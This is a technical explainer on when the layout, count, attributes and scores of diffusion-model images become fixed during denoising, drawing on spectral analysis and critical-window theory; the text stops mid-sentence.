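# When a Diffusion Model's Choices Are Fixed During Generation

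## How a diffusion model forms an image, and what it means for a choice to be fixed

A diffusion model generates images, video, sound or text by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps. Many widely used text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models. The user supplies a prompt, the program generates an array of random numbers, and a neural network turns that array into a picture over tens of passes. Because the picture forms gradually, its properties are not all fixed at the same step. The rough arrangement of a scene generally appears before its texture, and changing the prompt at the fortieth step may do nothing, even if the same change would have altered the whole picture at the second.

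A developer who trains a model on human ratings wants to know which steps led to a rating. An operator who screens for illegal images would rather stop generating one partway than screen it after it is finished. Anyone who wants to steer an image has to act while it can still be changed. All of them need to know when a property is "fixed", but researchers use that word to mean several different things.

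### From noise to image

Training starts from finished images. Write x_0 for an image, as a long list of numbers, and ε for a list of the same length filled with random Gaussian noise. The training program mixes the two:

x_σ = (1 − σ)x_0 + σε

The noise level σ is the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 for the image itself to 1 for pure noise. The network receives the mixed state, the noise level and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x_0, the direction from the image towards the noise. Models trained on this mixture, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are called flow-matching models. Older diffusion models predict the noise and weight the mixture differently. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) write the state for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as √ᾱ·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ)·ε. Dividing that state by the sum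 of its two weights gives the form above, with σ = √(1−ᾱ)/(√ᾱ + √(1−ᾱ)), so results from both families can be compared on the same σ axis.

Generation runs the other way. It begins at σ = 1 with a new draw of noise, and at each step the network predicts the velocity from the current state. One subtraction then gives an estimate of the finished image:

x̂_0 = x_σ − σv

The right-hand side is the clean-image prediction, x̂_0, and would equal x_0 if v were exactly ε − x_0. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) call it the Tweedie estimate in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* and note that it takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed everything in it. Training penalises squared error, and predicting the mean minimises that error, so x̂_0 approximates the mean of all the images that could have produced the current state. If a dog on the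 left and a dog on the right are equally compatible with that state, the prediction contains two faint dogs. The prediction is blurry near σ = 1 for the same reason.

A denoising step moves the state from σ to a lower level σ′. The simplest sampler does this by computing the predicted noise, ε̂ = x_σ + (1 − σ)v, and mixing it with x̂_0 in the new proportions: x_σ′ = (1 − σ′)x̂_0 + σ′ε̂. The network then predicts again from the new state, which contains a little less noise. The sequence of states from first to last is the trajectory.

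Most current models do all this on latents, which are compressed representations of images, instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved diffusion into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink images and rebuild them, to save computation. The autoencoder in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers per position, so the latent has a twelfth as many numbers as the original image. Viewing an unfinished prediction requires decoding it first.

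The prompt on its own usually has too weak an effect, and samplers amplify it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work with and without a condition by dropping the condition at random during training. At generation time the network makes both predictions, v_c with the prompt and v_∅ without it, and the sampler extrapolates from one through the other:

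v_g = v_∅ + g(v_c − v_∅)

At g = 1, the prompted prediction is unchanged. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect on the prediction, which in Ho and Salimans's experiments improved individual samples but made them less varied. Their weight w equals g − 1, while Yi and colleagues use w for g itself, so a reported guidance strength is ambiguous without its formula. With guidance, x̂_0 may no longer be an average, because extrapolating from two averages does not necessarily produce another average.

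### Samplers with and without fresh noise

The denoising step described above uses no randomness after the initial draw. Samplers of this kind are deterministic, and many papers call them ODE samplers because they follow an ordinary differential equation. A stochastic sampler, or SDE sampler, replaces part of the predicted noise with newly drawn noise at each step. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) showed that the same trained network can be used with both kinds of sampler. A setting η controls how much new noise is added, from 0, which adds none, to 1, which reproduces the sampler of the earlier diffusion models. The finished image depends only on the initial noise when η = 0, but repeated runs from the same initial noise produce very different images when η = 1.

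Reinforcement learning has brought stochastic samplers back into use for flow-matching models. It improves a model by comparing different images generated for the same prompt, but a deterministic sampler can produce only one image from a given starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore converts the deterministic sampler into a stochastic one. The new sampler removes somewhat more of the predicted noise and adds fresh noise to compensate, which keeps the overall distribution of states the same at every noise level. Savani and colleagues also start all the runs for a prompt from the same initial noise, so any difference in the results must come from the noise added along the way.

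With a deterministic sampler and an unchanged prompt, the initial noise determines every property of the final image. Any intermediate latent also fully determines the final image, so *DenseGRPO* (2026) gives that latent the final image's score. Under these conditions, a choice such as putting the dog on the left is fixed before the first step. Asking when a choice is fixed becomes interesting only when something changes partway through, such as fresh noise, a new prompt or some other intervention, and the answer can depend on what changes.

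Changing the number of steps is also a disturbance. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* reported that 20 steps often gave nearly the same high-level features as 1,000 from the same starting noise. Four steps were too few for that on FLUX.1-dev, a large modern model. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it from identical noise with 4 steps instead of 50 and got a different person, colours and layout. In few-step runs on four models, they then substituted the 50-step run's state at a noise level near 0.9 and let the runs finish. This reduced the distance to the 50-step image by 25–52%, so a large part of the divergence had arisen in the first step or two.

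### How much the initial noise settles

Users of these systems know the effect as luck with the seed, the number the program uses to generate its initial noise. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Determinism of Randomness* that changing only the seed can alter the composition, the quality and even how well the image follows the prompt. This follows from determinism. It is more surprising that particular features of the noise have similar effects under many different prompts.

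Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, drew 20,000 noise fields and generated images of five kinds of object from each, using five prompts per kind. They then ran an object detector on the images. For nearly a tenth of the fields, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place under all five of its prompts. The researchers traced this to "trigger patches", small regions of the noise that make an object likely to form there. When they pasted such a patch into another noise field, an object tended to appear at the new position, usually far more often than with a random patch.

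They also trained a detector to predict the ball's position from the noise alone, before any denoising. It scored 0.325 on mAP50, a 0-to-1 measure of detection accuracy that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough. A detector trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.201, presumably because objects tend to be near the middle of pictures whatever the noise. The difference between the scores, which is real but modest, reflects the information in the noise. When the detector also had to name the object, its accuracy dropped to 0.091, since the patches determine only where an object appears and the prompt determines what it is.

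The noise and the prompt can also conflict. Ban and colleagues prompted for an object on the right side while using noise with a strong trigger patch on the left. The object appeared on the right in 35.0% of images and on the left in 32.5%; the rest had an object on both sides or could not be classified. When the patch was on the right, matching the prompt, the object appeared there in 63.5% of images.

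The number of objects in an image also depends on the initial noise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 on up to 500,000 synthetic pictures with known counts, but exact accuracy stayed below 23%. When prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, half of the images from each noise field clustered around a number specific to that field, regardless of the number requested. Building a layout with the right number of objects into the initial noise raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%. Those pictures were line drawings pasted on grey, with up to 50 objects. In natural scenes with two to six objects, accuracy was already 74.8% with ordinary noise, and the same kind of change to the noise added about 12 points, so the prompt has much more influence over small counts.

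Duan and colleagues tested which part of the noise determines the composition. They split the noise into a coarse part, on most models the averages over 2×2 blocks, and the fine remainder. They then redrew one part, kept the other, and compared the early clean-image predictions with those of the original run, after subtracting what all seeds for the prompt had in common. When they redrew the fine part, the composition stayed in place, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 across four models. Redrawing the coarse part instead brought the similarity to within 0.04 of zero.

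### The choices that matter and the scores that measure them

Most of the details fixed along a trajectory, such as the exact position of each leaf, don't matter to anyone. People do care about the layout, the number of objects, attributes such as colour and material, the style, and fine quality, such as clean edges, plausible hands and legible lettering. Some choices matter for safety, including nudity and violence. Apparent age does too, because it determines whether a sexual image depicts a child.

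Researchers usually measure these properties with reward models, programs that score a finished image, and rarely have people judge each property separately. Different reward models mix the properties in different proportions. Several build on CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes CLIPScore as the cosine similarity between image and prompt in that space, a measure that involves no human preferences.

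PickScore is CLIP further trained on such preferences. In the app behind *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), users wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose one. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) did the same on a larger scale for its score, HPSv2, with 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images. For *ImageReward* (2023), trained annotators rated images on agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that ImageReward therefore emphasizes agreement with the prompt more than PickScore does. The aesthetic score comes from a small network that uses CLIP's features of the image to predict how beautiful people would find it. The prompt is not an input, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject can score well.

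GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and which object has which colour. An object detector checks for the requested objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and each image passes or fails (*IRIS*, 2025). Of all these instruments, GenEval comes closest to measuring layout, count and attributes separately. The largest model in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper scored 0.74 overall in 2024, and by May 2026 *EPIC* (2026) reported 90.0% and called the benchmark substantially saturated. An audit with GPT-5.5 also found images that satisfied the prompt but that GenEval's evaluator had failed.

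None of the six is a safety detector. ImageReward's annotators considered harmlessness, but the model gives each image a single score, so a low score could mean that the image is violent or just that it is ugly.

### Four senses of "fixed"

An attribute is *readable* at a given noise level if its final value can be predicted from the current state. The simplest test is to decode the clean-image prediction and look at it. In one FLUX.1-dev run that Duan and colleagues illustrate, the woman's pose and hat are recognisable at σ ≈ 0.97, and the orb in her hand by about 0.9. Testing readability involves no intervention, and the result depends on who or what is reading. Ban and colleagues' detector extracted some information about positions at σ = 1, where a person sees only static. Guidance also made the outcome harder to read from the clean-image prediction in Duan and colleagues' measurements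 on three models. The coarsest part of the very first prediction agreed with the finished image at a cosine of 0.79 to 0.86 without guidance, but 0.35 to 0.63 at the models' usual guidance strength. The sampler was deterministic in both cases, so the outcome was equally determined with or without guidance.

An attribute is *locked against a new prompt* at a given step when replacing the prompt from that step on no longer changes the attribute. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses "locked" in this way and tests about 800 descriptions covering age, gender, style, colour, weather and many kinds of object. Sammani and colleagues resampled the initial noise whenever it would have produced the attribute under the original prompt, since the attribute could otherwise have been wrongly attributed to the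 new prompt. Yi and colleagues removed the prompt late in generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5, rather than replacing it, and found that the image barely changed. This is weaker evidence of locking, because an absent prompt does not push the image towards any alternative.

An attribute is *locked against fresh noise* if it comes out the same every time the run is continued from the current state with the same prompt and newly drawn noise. With a stochastic sampler, an experimenter can test this by finishing the run repeatedly from a saved state, because the sampler draws new noise itself. With a deterministic sampler, the experimenter has to add the noise, and the result depends on which noise is used. Duan and colleagues took images made in very few steps, mixed noise back in, and continued with many small steps. With the original noise, the run reached the image that a normal 50-step run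 produces only when it restarted from above σ = 0.99. With fresh noise, it reached neither that image nor the few-step image it had started from.

Finally, the *score* may be fixed, meaning that later changes to the image no longer affect it. Savani and colleagues used PickScore to score the predicted image at every step for 256 GenEval prompts. The average change in score from one step to the next was large at first and shrank towards the end. These were undisturbed training runs, so a deliberate late intervention could still ruin the score. A different reward model could also give a different curve.

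A choice can be fixed in one of these four senses before it is fixed in the others. Suppose the prompt asks for three cups on a table. The number of cups may already be readable and safe from fresh noise when switching to a prompt for five cups would still add two. GenEval's verdict may be final while the glaze on the cups is still blurred, and a preference score could still rise or fall depending on how the glaze turns out. For safety, the useful case is when a monitor can already read an attribute and a new prompt can still change it.

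### Noise level is not the same as progress through the steps

Suppose an experiment shows that layout settles above σ = 0.9. How many steps is that? With evenly spaced noise levels it would be the first tenth of the run, but large flow-matching models space theirs unevenly. If u is the fraction of steps remaining, a common schedule is

σ = su/(1 + (s − 1)u)

where s is called the shift. The argument for it in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* begins with a picture in which every pixel has the same value. Each noisy pixel is then a separate reading of that value, and averaging n of them leaves an error of σ/((1 − σ)√n). Doubling the width and height quadruples n and halves the error, so a larger picture needs more noise to hide the same content. Equating the errors at two resolutions gives the formula, with s as the ratio of the side lengths. Real pictures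 are not uniform, so the developers chose the value by asking people. Raters clearly preferred shifts above 1.5 and cared less about differences beyond that, and the team settled on s = 3 for images of 1024×1024 pixels.

| Steps completed | σ with even spacing (s = 1) | σ with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
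| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With s = 3, the noise level has fallen only to 0.92 after a fifth of the steps, and the state reaches equal parts image and noise after three quarters of them. The noise level σ now stays above 0.9 for the first quarter of the run. The inverse conversion, from σ to u, is u = σ/(s − (s − 1)σ).

The shift can vary even within one model. FLUX.1 adjusts it to the size of the image, through a parameter that rises from 0.5 at 256 image tokens to 1.15 at 4,096, according to *TIDE* (2026). Step 10 of 50 is therefore a different noise level in a small image than in a large one. Step numbers are even less informative in very short runs. The default 4-step schedule of FLUX.1-dev crosses all noise levels above 0.9 in a single step. Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio instead of step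 numbers, as *Precise* (2026) does. For flow-matching models this is log((1 − σ)²/σ²), which is 0 at σ = 0.5 and about −4.4 at σ = 0.9.

Papers also differ on which way time runs. Savani and colleagues put noise at t = 1 and the image at t = 0. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) introduces flow matching with noise at 0 and data at 1, and *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which concerns speech, had to rewrite Flow-GRPO's update rule because its own time variable ran in the opposite direction. Yi and colleagues count down through 50 steps, so their t = 40 comes near the beginning of generation. Several papers also reserve σ for the amount of fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at each step.

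From here on, σ means the share of noise in the current state, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation. "Early" means when σ is near 1, and percentages of steps count from the start of generation.

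## Predicting from spatial frequencies when layout and detail can appear

A short calculation explains why layout usually emerges before texture. It uses one fact about pictures and one about noise, but no neural network.

### The signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency

Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. The spatial frequency k of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the picture. A bright sky above a dark field is mostly a wave with k near 1, while hair, grass and small lettering need waves with k in the dozens or hundreds. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave, and running it backwards rebuilds the picture exactly.

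The power spectrum is the average squared strength at each frequency. In natural images it falls steeply as frequency k rises, approximately as C/k^α, where C is the power at k = 1 and α is often close to 2. With α = 2, waves with ten times as many cycles have a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency (it is "white") because its values are independent of each other.

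The Fourier transform of a mixture is the mixture of the transforms. The formula x_σ = (1 − σ)x_0 + σε therefore holds at each frequency separately. The image contributes power (1 − σ)²·C/k^α and the noise, which has variance 1, contributes σ². Their ratio is

R = ((1 − σ)/σ)² · C/k^α

Signal and noise are equally strong when R = 1, which happens at σ = √C/(√C + k^(α/2)). With C = 100 and α = 2, this becomes σ = 10/(10 + k). A wave with k = 1 becomes as strong as the noise at σ = 0.91, when the state is still ten parts noise to one part image. A wave with k = 10 does so at σ = 0.50, and one with k = 100 at σ = 0.09.

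The spectrum of latents could in principle look quite different. Xiao, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, measured it. They encoded 100,000 images with FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder and fitted the power law to the result, then did the same for ordinary pixels. Inserting their fits into the formula gives the noise levels at which R = 1:

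| Spectrum | C | α | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| FLUX.1-dev latents, 1024×1024 images | 204 | 1.92 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Pixels, 512×512 images | 3,745 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The latents follow the law a little less closely than the pixels do, but their power also falls steeply with frequency. The latents of WAN 2.1, a video model, had an exponent of 2.42. With a schedule shift of 3, the three FLUX crossings come after about 17%, 66% and 92% of the steps.

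In *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*, Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) built an image generator that learns to reverse blurring. To compare it with ordinary diffusion, they plotted the spectra of increasingly noisy images. The noise obscured the highest frequencies first and the lowest last. Generation reverses this process, so it has to proceed from coarse to fine, even though nobody designed it to. Dieleman's essay *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) gave the idea its usual name. An autoregressive model generates one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it, as many language models do with words. Dieleman described image diffusion as "approximate autoregression in the frequency domain". It is approximate because a diffusion model updates every frequency at every step, and R rises smoothly through 1.

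### Detail starts forming before it rises above the noise

R = 1 is a convenient marker, but nothing special happens there. A network can pool weak evidence from many waves, just as it can from many noisy pixels. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which a frequency first matters. Write P for C/k^α. If the image is Gaussian at that frequency, the best possible velocity prediction differs from pure noise by a mean squared amount R(1 + P)/(1 + R). They chose a tolerance δ and called the frequency active once the difference exceeds it, which happens at

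σ = 1/(1 + √(δ/(P(1 + P − δ))))

With the default δ = 0.01, waves with k = 32 in FLUX latents become active at σ ≈ 0.85. At that point, the image has less than 1% of the noise's power at that frequency, and R does not reach 1 until σ = 0.34.

To test the criterion, Xiao and colleagues blocked each frequency until its activation point. At every step they overwrote the inactive frequencies with the initial noise, scaled to the current noise level, so the model could not form structure at those frequencies. With δ at 0.001 or below, the images looked almost normal. At around 0.05 they became blurry, and larger values produced ghosting and a bus labelled "CHOOLBUS". On the FLUX spectrum, δ = 0.05 blocks k = 32 until σ ≈ 0.72. Fine structure was thus already forming at more than twice the noise level at which R = 1.

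The same team also ran the early steps at half the width and height, which removes the finer waves altogether, and enlarged the state later. They tested this on Z-Image, a text-to-image model that uses the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, and kept the number of steps at 50. GenEval fell only from 0.745 to 0.730, but T2I-CompBench, which also tests whether the composition matches the prompt, fell from 0.731 to 0.658. Brief fine-tuning for the new procedure raised the T2I-CompBench score to 0.725. Most of that loss therefore occurred because the network had not been trained for the procedure, and the network can compose a scene almost as well without the finer waves in the early steps.

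### Measuring the order in actual runs

Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, measured how far each frequency band had progressed at each step. They took the clean-image prediction from a deterministic run, applied the Fourier transform and compared the result with that of the finished image:

progress = 1 − |X_0 − X̂_0|²/|X_0|²

Here X_0 is the finished image's component at one frequency, and X̂_0 is the prediction of it. A value of 0 means the prediction is no better than a blank, and 1 means it matches the final result. Averaged over many runs, the low-frequency bands approached 1 early, while the highest filled in gradually and finished only at the end.

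The measured progress is very uneven across frequencies, but this does not by itself show a departure from training. Davidson and colleagues also infer that the states in real runs are far from anything in the network's training, because the image's share of the training mixture is 1 − σ at every frequency. That share describes how much of the image a state contains, whereas progress describes how accurate a prediction is, so the two are not comparable. The spectrum predicts uneven progress even for a perfect denoiser. For Gaussian images, the progress in a deterministic run is 1 − (1 − √(R/(1 + R)))². In the worked example at σ = 0.5, that is 1.00 for k = 1, 0.91 for k = 10 and 0.19 for k = 100, although the image's share is 0.5 in all three cases.

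The team used its measurements to build a new stochastic sampler. Noise added in one frequency band tends to affect the same band of the finished image, so the sampler adds less noise to bands that are nearly finished and more to the others, keeping the total noise constant. On SiT-XL/2, a latent model of ImageNet photographs, this improved FID from 8.26 to 6.27 without guidance. (FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.) Shuffling the schedule in time made the results worse, which is some evidence that the measured timing is meaningful.

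Neither of these measurements accounts for the information that the bands share. A sharp edge consists of waves at many frequencies, lined up with each other, so part of the fine bands can be predicted from the coarse ones. An experimenter who works out separately when each band appears will count this shared information several times.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, remove the overlap. Their method compares two denoisers at the same noise level, one that receives only the noisy picture and one that is also given a feature of the clean picture, such as a frequency band. If the feature reduces the squared error, the noisy picture did not yet fully reveal it. For ideal denoisers an exact identity connects this reduction to information:

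information gained per unit of log γ = ½ · γ · (error without the feature − error with it)

where γ = ((1 − σ)/σ)² is the overall signal-to-noise ratio. The curve peaks where information about the feature enters the state fastest. To separate the bands, Pan and colleagues supply them cumulatively. One denoiser gets the coarsest band, the next gets the two coarsest, and so on, and each additional reduction in error belongs to the band just added.

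On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, the curves overlapped heavily when each band was treated separately. With the cumulative method, they peaked in order from coarse to fine. The same order appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. This is the most careful confirmation of spectral autoregression so far, but it covers only small images in pixel space.

For latent-space models, the researchers dated three other features: the class of the main object, a mask showing where the object is, and the edges within the mask. They used the same ImageNet pictures in four representations, and the order changed from one to another:

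- In pixels, the mask came before the class, so the object's place and outline entered before its identity.
- VAVAE, a latent space trained to agree with a vision model's features, put the class first, but the mask and the edges overlapped.
- RAE, built directly on such features, gave a clean order of class, mask and edges, with peaks at log-ratios of −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75. These correspond to σ ≈ 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71.
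- SDVAE, the autoencoder from the original latent diffusion work, also deviated from the clean order.

Of the four, SDVAE is probably the best guide to Stable Diffusion and FLUX, whose autoencoders also aim mainly to reconstruct the picture. Applying RAE's tidy sequence to them would be a mistake.

These results come from single training runs, and they can depend on the order in which the denoisers receive the features. Pan and colleagues tried giving the mask before the class only for RAE, where the class still peaked first. They did not test another order in pixels, where the surprising result rests on small differences. Adding the mask lowered the error from 0.0540 to 0.0518, and adding the edges lowered it only to 0.0516. Their records also show that the conclusions can depend on whether training starts from a pretrained model or from scratch.

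### Whether generation has to go from coarse to fine

The spectral argument depends on white noise. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) trained models with a process called EqualSNR, in which the variance of the noise at each frequency is proportional to the image's power there. The factor C/k^α then cancels and R is the same for all frequencies at any step, so the noise does not make layout appear before detail.

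The resulting models performed about as well as standard ones on the usual image benchmarks. Coarse-to-fine order therefore comes from adding white noise to images whose power falls as spatial frequency rises, and generating good images does not require it.

The equal-rate models were even better at fine detail. A simple classifier using two statistics of the high frequencies could tell the standard model's images from real ones, but it did poorly on images from the equal-rate model, EqualSNR. Falck and colleagues trace the difference to the size of the steps. White noise destroys the high frequencies within a few steps. The standard stochastic sampler assumes that each reverse step has a Gaussian distribution, which is accurate only when the corresponding forward step adds little noise relative to the signal. In a test on CIFAR-10 with white noise, the true distribution was almost 60 times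 as far from Gaussian at a high frequency as at a low one, but with equal rates the two distances were nearly the same.

They also define a process that reverses the order, putting detail first, but their experiments concentrate on EqualSNR, which removes the order. Its success doesn't show that reversing the order would work. Making the order stricter has not clearly helped. In a comparison that Davidson and colleagues report, Rissanen and colleagues' deblurring model had a worse FID than a standard diffusion model, with 11.02 against 9.75 on cat pictures and 17.76 against 13.07 on churches, though the two models also differ in other ways.

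One result suggests the opposite. When Pan and colleagues trained models of the same size on all four representations, RAE learned fastest, reaching a FID of 8.4 against 78.5 for pixels, and it also had the cleanest order. But that order was of class, mask and edges, not frequencies, and the researchers do not claim that it caused the faster learning. Either way, coarse waves emerge first in existing systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, because their developers trained them with white noise.

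### Why a frequency band is not an attribute

The attributes that people care about usually span more than one frequency band. Apparent age depends on the coarse proportions of the head and body and on the fine texture of the skin. Nudity involves an outline, large areas of colour and small anatomical details. A dog may be identifiable from its silhouette or only from its coat, depending on the pose.

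The relevant frequencies also depend on how large a figure is in the frame. A pattern that repeats twice across a figure has k = 2 if the figure fills the frame, but k = 16 if the figure occupies an eighth of the width. In the worked example, R reaches 1 at σ = 0.83 for k = 2 and at σ = 0.38 for k = 16. A safety check timed for portraits could therefore come too early for a person in the background.

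The spectrum strictly limits what can be known about the clean image at a given noise level. By a standard result of information theory, one wave component with ratio R carries at most ½·log₂(1 + R) bits of information about that image. Summed over all the components of a FLUX latent except its overall average, the limit is about 8 bits at σ = 0.99 and somewhat under 80 at σ = 0.97. That is very little for a whole picture, but an attribute such as whether the picture contains nudity is only one bit, so it could be readable almost from the beginning. We can't tell from the limit which bits arrive first. The limit also assumes that the noise is independent of the image, as in training or after fresh noise is added, so it does not apply to a deterministic run.

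Even after a frequency band has risen well above the noise, the content of the image may not be fixed. A clear outline may still fit a dog or a wolf, and the choice between them may depend on finer waves that emerge much later. Conversely, a prompt that asks for a dog can make a wolf very unlikely before any wave is visible. To find when the choice is made, researchers calculate critical windows by comparing the states that lead to a dog with those that lead to a wolf and finding where they separate.

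## Predicting when one outcome wins over its alternatives

A critical window is a short range of noise levels in which generation settles one attribute of the final image. These windows exist even though denoising is gradual and every step of the sampler works the same way. An example with two equally likely outcomes can be solved exactly and shows how they arise.

### Two outcomes under noise

Suppose the finished images form two Gaussian clouds, dogs centred at μ and wolves at −μ, each with variance 1 in every direction. The theoretical papers on this subject mostly add noise as

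x_t = e^(−t)x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2t))z

where z is Gaussian noise and t is 0 for the finished image and large for almost pure noise. Dividing by the sum of the two weights converts t to σ, as before.

Adding noise moves the centres closer together, to ±e^(−t)μ, but each cloud keeps a variance of 1. The log-odds that a noisy state x_t came from the dog cloud are then 2e^(−t)μ·x_t. For states that did come from the dog cloud, the log-odds have a mean of 2e^(−2t)‖μ‖² and a variance of twice that, where ‖μ‖ is half the original distance between the centres.

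During generation, t falls, and each unit decrease multiplies the mean log-odds by e², or about 7.4. At t = ln‖μ‖ + 1 the mean log-odds are 0.27, which is close to even odds. At t = ln‖μ‖ they are 2, and at t = ln‖μ‖ − 1 they are 14.8, or odds of over two million to one. The log-odds grow smoothly, but the probability stays near one half while they are small and near one once they are large, so nearly all of its change happens in between.

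If a perfect stochastic sampler continues from a noisy state, it produces a dog with exactly the probability that these log-odds imply. The calculation therefore gives the point at which the choice becomes locked against fresh noise. The table shows how often a state that came from a dog leads to a dog again:

| t | Mean log-odds | Same outcome again | σ if ‖μ‖ = 20 | σ if ‖μ‖ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
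| ln‖μ‖ + 1 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ln‖μ‖ | 2 | 78% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| ln‖μ‖ − 1 | 14.8 | over 99% | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Widely separated alternatives are settled earlier because it takes more noise to hide the difference between them. Separation here means distance in the model's own representation, regardless of how important the difference seems to people. Changing the background alters numbers throughout the latent, while adding a smile alters only a few.

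The window has the same width in t for both separations, but not in steps. With a schedule shift of 3, the range in the table runs from 5% to 29% of the way through the steps for ‖μ‖ = 20, and from 22% to 74% for ‖μ‖ = 4, which is about half of all the steps.

### Symmetry breaking, speciation and collapse

In a single trajectory, the same transition happens when the midpoint between the outcomes becomes unstable. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses this for a data set of two numbers, −1 and 1. It describes the average push of a stochastic sampler as a landscape and the state as a ball rolling downhill. At high noise there is one valley, at 0. When the weight of the data in the mixture rises past √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, which is σ ≈ 0.54, the bottom of the valley becomes a ridge with a new valley on either side. Random pushes before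 this point die away because the ball rolls back to the middle, and much later ones are too weak to move it over the ridge. Near the critical point the slope amplifies them, so the noise added there almost entirely determines the outcome. The mean log-odds at that point are 1.41, so the ridge appears close to the centre of the window in the two-cloud example.

Raya and Ambrogioni tested the idea on trained image models by skipping the early steps and starting from Gaussian noise at a later point. On every data set, FID stayed roughly constant up to some starting point and then deteriorated sharply. Starting late also lets a fast sampler use more of its steps on the rest of the run. With five deterministic steps, a version of this method improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 44.61 to 26.36. The early steps can still influence which image a given starting noise produces, because FID measures the whole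 collection of images. In Duan and colleagues' few-step runs, that influence was large.

Real data sets do not come with a known μ. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a quantity that anyone can compute from the images: Λ, the variance along the direction in which they vary most. They call the moment when a trajectory commits to a class its speciation time, and predict it from Λe^(−2t) = 1, or

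t_S = ½ log Λ

In the two-cloud example, Λ is ‖μ‖² + 1, so t_S is almost exactly ln‖μ‖. The 1 on the right-hand side is a convention, and the researchers note that another number of the same order of magnitude would also work.

They tested the formula by cloning, which meant copying the state at time t and finishing the two copies with independent noise. On five data sets with two classes each, the probability that both copies ended in the same class rose from one half to one, and the curves looked similar when time was divided by the predicted t_S. For pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 in 16×16 images and 12.11 in 32×32 images, which moves the predicted speciation from σ ≈ 0.59 to σ ≈ 0.77. Four times as many pixels gave about four times the variance, the same effect that led developers to shift the noise schedule for larger images.

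The derivation assumes two classes that account for the largest variation in the data, and a network that has learned its training set exactly. *Score Shocks* by Sarkar (2026) starts from the Burgers equation, which physicists use to model shock waves, and derives the same critical time for two equal Gaussians. Sarkar also calculated that errors in the network's prediction grow exponentially near the boundary between the two outcomes, so an inaccurate network could produce the wrong proportions of dogs and wolves even if each animal looks right.

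If learning is exact, there is a second transition, called collapse, after which each trajectory moves toward a single training image. Avoiding collapse would require a number of training images that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Biroli and colleagues observed collapse by training on only 200 to 2,000 images. In practice, networks learn a smoother approximation, which prevents collapse if the training set is large enough.

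### Choices within choices

Most images involve several nested choices, such as an animal, then a cat, then a brown cat. Suppose someone adds noise to a picture of a brown cat and then denoises it. With very little noise, the result is still a brown cat, and with a lot, it could be anything the model produces. Li and Chen (2024) proved in *Critical windows* that an intermediate amount of noise can produce a random cat, provided that noisy brown cats are almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general at that noise level, while noisy cats still barely overlap with noisy images of anything else. More noise leads to broader categories. Generation settles these choices in the opposite order, with "cat" before "brown".

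Their proof applies to mixtures of strongly log-concave components, which are roughly clusters with a single peak and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also needs limits on how steeply the density changes, and its error bound can grow with the dimension of the data. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed these restrictions and extended the result to language models. They measure overlap by the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The two conditions become

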